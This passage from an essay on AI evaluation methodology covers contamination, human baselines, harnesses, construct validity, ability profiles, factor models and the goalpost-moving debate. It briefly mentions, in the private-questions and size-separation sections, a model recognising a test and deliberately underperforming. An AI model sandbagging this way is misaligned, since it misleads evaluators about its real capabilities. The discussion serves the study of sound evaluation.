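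The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An article can also leave out a justification that exists, so a missing one doesn't prove the benchmark is bad. The review covered conference papers, so it excluded benchmarks that companies publish without peer review.

### Skilled, hostile questioning

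The few hostile questioners among Jones and Bergen's judges were the most accurate, which is weak evidence for this design.

An expert can identify a machine by something unrelated to intelligence, as French's seagull example showed. Identifying machines this way may be getting harder. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports 72,191 short tests of whether judges could tell 37 AI systems from people. One of the six tasks was word association, which is close to what French had in mind.

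Hostile questioning works better when the questioner looks for things the system can't do rather than signs that it's a machine. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* says the Loebner contests rewarded programs for faking typing errors, and similarly recommends testing whether a system can do useful work. A judge in such a test would have no reason to reward faked errors, because they would be checking the result of the job.

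Designers can also be too hostile to one system, as the reversed Winograd schemas showed.

### Fresh, private questions

Private questions are the best protection against contamination. Models scored significantly lower on new problems that researchers wrote in the style of GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Bean and colleagues think contamination is the likely cause. FrontierMath's withheld problems also made it possible to check whether OpenAI's access had inflated its scores.

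But answering private questions correctly only shows that a model can answer more questions of the same kind. Gemini recognised ARC's colour code without having seen the private puzzles. Bean and colleagues add that a popular benchmark slowly shapes the whole field because researchers keep the techniques that do well on it, which can happen even if no questions leak.

Keeping questions private also matters less for safety tests than one might expect. A leaked question usually makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which is less harmful than making it look safer. The exception is a model that recognises the test and deliberately performs below its ability.

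### Human baselines and harnesses

Researchers who publish a human baseline should state who the participants were, what help they had and how many attempts they got. WinoGrande pooled three people's answers and ARC-AGI-3 left out players who gave up, so "human level" meant something different in each test.

Perfectly equal conditions are probably impossible, because a model has read more than anyone could in a lifetime and nobody can take that away.

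Reporting scores from several harnesses is a reasonable way around this. Readers learned much more from ARC Prize's two scores for Astra than they would have from either alone. But people quote whichever score suits them, as news reports did when they compared scores from different harnesses.

Which score to use depends on the decision. Anyone ranking models needs to run them all in the same harness. A safety tester should use the highest score that any reasonable harness produces, because people who want to misuse a model will look for that harness too.

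### When different methods agree

Testers can also measure one capability in two very different ways. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table that shows how scores correlate when testers measure several traits, each by several methods. Scores for the same trait should agree across methods (convergent validity), and scores for different traits should agree less (discriminant validity).

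Suppose testers measure mathematical reasoning and social understanding in 50 models, using both multiple-choice questions and written answers. The correlations below are invented.

| Scores compared | Good pattern | Bad pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics by multiple choice and mathematics by written answer | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Mathematics by multiple choice and social understanding by multiple choice | 0.40 | 0.80 |
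| Mathematics by multiple choice and social understanding by written answer | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Under Campbell and Fiske's rules, two tests of mathematics in different formats should correlate more strongly than tests of different traits, whether or not those tests share a format. If two multiple-choice tests of different traits correlate more strongly than the two mathematics tests, the multiple-choice tests are probably measuring skill at multiple choice. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) applies the same rules to ergonomic assessments in factories.

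*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the method to 56 AI benchmarks. It ranks models on each benchmark and checks whether two benchmarks' rankings agree more when both are supposed to measure the same concept. It also checks whether benchmarks that share only a method agree more than they should.

The three-party Turing test would do badly here as a measure of intelligence, since it put GPT-4o level with ELIZA.

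Different ways of measuring a model's personality can also give different results. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares models' descriptions of themselves with ratings of 2,500 of their responses and reports a gap between the two, so a questionnaire is a poor substitute for observing how a model behaves.

Averaging many tests doesn't solve the problem. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) gives the example of a model that scores very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. If the theory behind the test predicts that the two go together, the theory doesn't fit that model, and averaging the scores hides the conflict.

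Two methods can agree and still be wrong if they share a flaw. METR used several methods to estimate how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, but Anthropic supplied much of the data for all of them.

### Results outside the test

The most convincing evidence that a test tracks a capability is the system's success at a task nobody prepared it for. The 2026 proofs did more for FrontierMath's credibility than any feature of its design. Unfavorable results are equally useful, as when METR asked maintainers to judge AI-written code that had passed its tests.

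This evidence usually comes late, and for some dangerous capabilities testers can't responsibly wait for it. Validating a test of bioweapons knowledge this way would mean waiting to see who builds a weapon. Testers have to check such scores against something safer that they can measure sooner, such as how much a model helps novices with harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills.

### Ability profiles

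An easier way to check a method's predictions is to withhold some questions from it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) did this with a system that rates questions and models on the same scales.

1. They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, with levels from 0 (none) to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes.
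2. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every rubric. Take the puzzle where Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the reader has to say where Sally will look. It might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.
3. They gave the questions to 15 language models. For each kind of demand, they grouped the questions by level, left out any that demanded more of something else, and worked out how often the model succeeded at each level.
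4. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the results. A model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time, much like METR's time horizon but with rated difficulty in place of human working time.

Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower that percentage to below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3.

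The scale for length deals with a common trick, such as putting ten easy sums in one question and requiring all ten answers to be right. A model that gets each sum right 95% of the time would pass that question only about 60% of the time, though the mathematics is no harder.

The ratings also show that a set of civil service exam questions meant to measure logical reasoning required a good deal of almost every other ability. Several tests of reasoning about time covered such a narrow range of difficulty that they could hardly separate strong models from weak ones.

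Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using the question's 18 ratings and how hard the answer is to guess. They then paired questions the model had got right with questions it had got wrong, and measured how often the program gave the first a higher chance of success. Guessing would score 50%. The program scored 84% on questions from familiar tasks, 81% on new tasks and 75% on new benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned on the questions' full text did equally well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones.

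That is good evidence that the scales measure something real. But on new benchmarks the predictions got worse mainly for reasoning models, whose performance people most need to predict. OpenAI's o1 was the strongest model in the study, and too few questions were hard enough to find its limits. It is also unclear whether GPT-4o can rate the difficulty of problems far beyond its own ability.

### Separating capability from size

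In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) uses only test scores. Psychologists often look for a few hidden abilities that explain why people's scores on different tests are correlated. This method can mislead when applied to language models, because bigger models do better on nearly everything, so the main "ability" it finds may largely be size.

Kearns's model puts size in explicitly. It has two steps:

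fₖ = wₖ log n + uₖ

yᵢ = Lᵢ₁f₁ + … + Lᵢ₅f₅ + eᵢ

Here n is the number of parameters in a language model, the numbers that training adjusts. fₖ is one of five capabilities, wₖ is how much model size contributes to it, and uₖ is the part that size doesn't explain. yᵢ is the score on task i, corrected for guessing, and each L is how much the task depends on a capability. eᵢ is measurement error, such as the effect of oddly worded instructions.

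Suppose two models are the same size, and one does better on every logic task. Size can't explain the difference, so it counts as part of u, the unexplained part of a capability. If the model does better on only one task, the difference counts as part of that task's error.

Kearns fitted a statistical model to the results of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks. An ordinary analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Kearns's statistical model produced three large factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. These roughly matched simple counting and parsing, reasoning with some feel for language, and keeping track of many steps.

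Kearns's results don't quite support the paper's conclusion that the dominant factor was mostly a stand-in for size. When Kearns corrected the scores for guessing but left size out, the three main factors (41%, 37% and 14%) were almost the same as with size included. So the correction seems to have split up the dominant factor, and adding size did little. Size also explained only about 47% of the variation in the dominant factor.

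Kearns hid each task in turn and predicted the best models' scores on it. The average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the leading alternative and 3.56 for size alone. The improvement over the leading alternative is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and one task accounts for about 70% of it.

The data also bear on whether machines have anything like "general intelligence". Scores on the 19 tasks had an average correlation of 0.64, or 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of model size. Models that do well on one task therefore tend to do well on others, but their abilities may not group the way people's do. Kearns describes an earlier study in which Ilić and Gignac tried to sort 591 models' scores into categories from human psychology and couldn't get an acceptable fit. That is a problem for definitions of AGI that use those categories.

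Kearns's model would be hard to use on the most important systems, because the leading companies seldom say how many parameters their models have. Neither method would detect a model that deliberately underperforms on every task, since both rely on its answers being an accurate measure of its ability.

### Should people remain the yardstick?

In August 2026 seven researchers argued in *Science* that we should stop judging AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace a person. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from a research centre at Cambridge, lists the three things they want to assess instead. Diversity is whether a system has the right mix of strengths and weaknesses for a particular role. Partnership is whether working with it makes people more capable or leaves them dependent. Systemicity is whether using it is good for society.

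Three of the seven also worked on the ability profiles. These fit the idea of diversity well, and a profile has no single point at which a model becomes human-level. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) go further and want researchers to stop giving AI human tests altogether. The driving test illustrates the problem because its writers left out whatever they could assume about human drivers.

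Relying on the Turing test also has a practical cost. Marcus told Communications of the ACM that society is betting enormous sums on AGI being close, partly because language models arguably pass the test.

Still, many decisions depend on comparing a system with people. An employer wants to know whether a system can do an employee's job, and one of Anthropic's criteria is whether a model could replace its research staff. Outsiders can also understand a score like "two hours of a programmer's work" more easily than "level 4.3". Even the ability profiles use human comparison, because their scale for length depends on how long a competent person would need.

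Sorting evidence into tiers can also make a test less crude. Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that Chen and colleagues' *Nature* comment used tiers ranging from adequate conversation to olympiad medals and PhD-level problems. A reader who rejects the conclusion can at least say which tier they think is missing.

Comparing machines with people is still useful wherever a machine might do a person's work or pass for a person. It is much less useful for judging AI in general. For some dangers it is the wrong comparison, since a model could be worse than any expert at biology and still help a novice build a weapon. That danger comes from a person and a model working together, though not in the kind of partnership the *Science* article advocates.

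### Do critics keep moving the goalposts?

Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* argues that beating people at chess or Go was never enough for critics, who then wanted PhD-level mathematics, prizewinning fiction and stock market fortunes. The article says that GPT-4.5 barely made the news when it passed the Turing test in 2025.

There is something to this. Goertzel's complaint that Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself would have sounded very strange in 1990.

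But several of the best objections came before machines passed the tests. Shieber criticised personas and short chats twenty years before Eugene Goostman. Hofstadter warned about Winograd schemas eight years before a model scored 90%. Kurzweil and Kapor wrote two-hour interviews into their wager in 2002. The charge also tends to treat critics as one person, but those who thought chess required intelligence may never have agreed with those who now ask for a great novel.

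Enthusiasts also change the standard for machine intelligence, by making it easier to meet. The organisers of the 2014 contest treated Turing's forecast as a pass mark, and Forrester announced the first stage of AGI under its own modest definition.

A revision is justified when it responds to something people have learned about the test, and it's an excuse when it responds only to the result. These questions help to tell the two apart:

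- Has anyone shown, apart from the disputed pass, that a system can succeed without the capability?
- Did critics raise the objection before the pass?
- Would the same objection disqualify most people?
- Have the critics said what result would change their minds?

The Winograd schema designers' claim that their own test was inadequate largely holds up against these questions. Elazar and colleagues' experiment with fragments settles the first question, and the designers had warned about leaked answers in 2012. The same objection would apply to a person who had memorised the answers. The designers' case is weakest on the last question, because they haven't set a pass mark for the kinds of test they now prefer.

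ARC-AGI-4 is harder to judge. ARC Prize had good grounds for replacing version 1, and its staff warned that beating version 3 wouldn't prove AGI. But ARC Prize hasn't yet shown that a model can master version 3's games and still be unable to invent anything, and the year's results in mathematics are evidence against that. Most people seldom invent much, so many could fail tasks that demand real originality.

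Chollet says we will have AGI when nobody can find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. No score would satisfy this condition, because someone could always keep searching for such tasks. ARC Prize could fix this by publishing, before version 4 launches in 2027, the score on it that they would accept as evidence that AI can invent.
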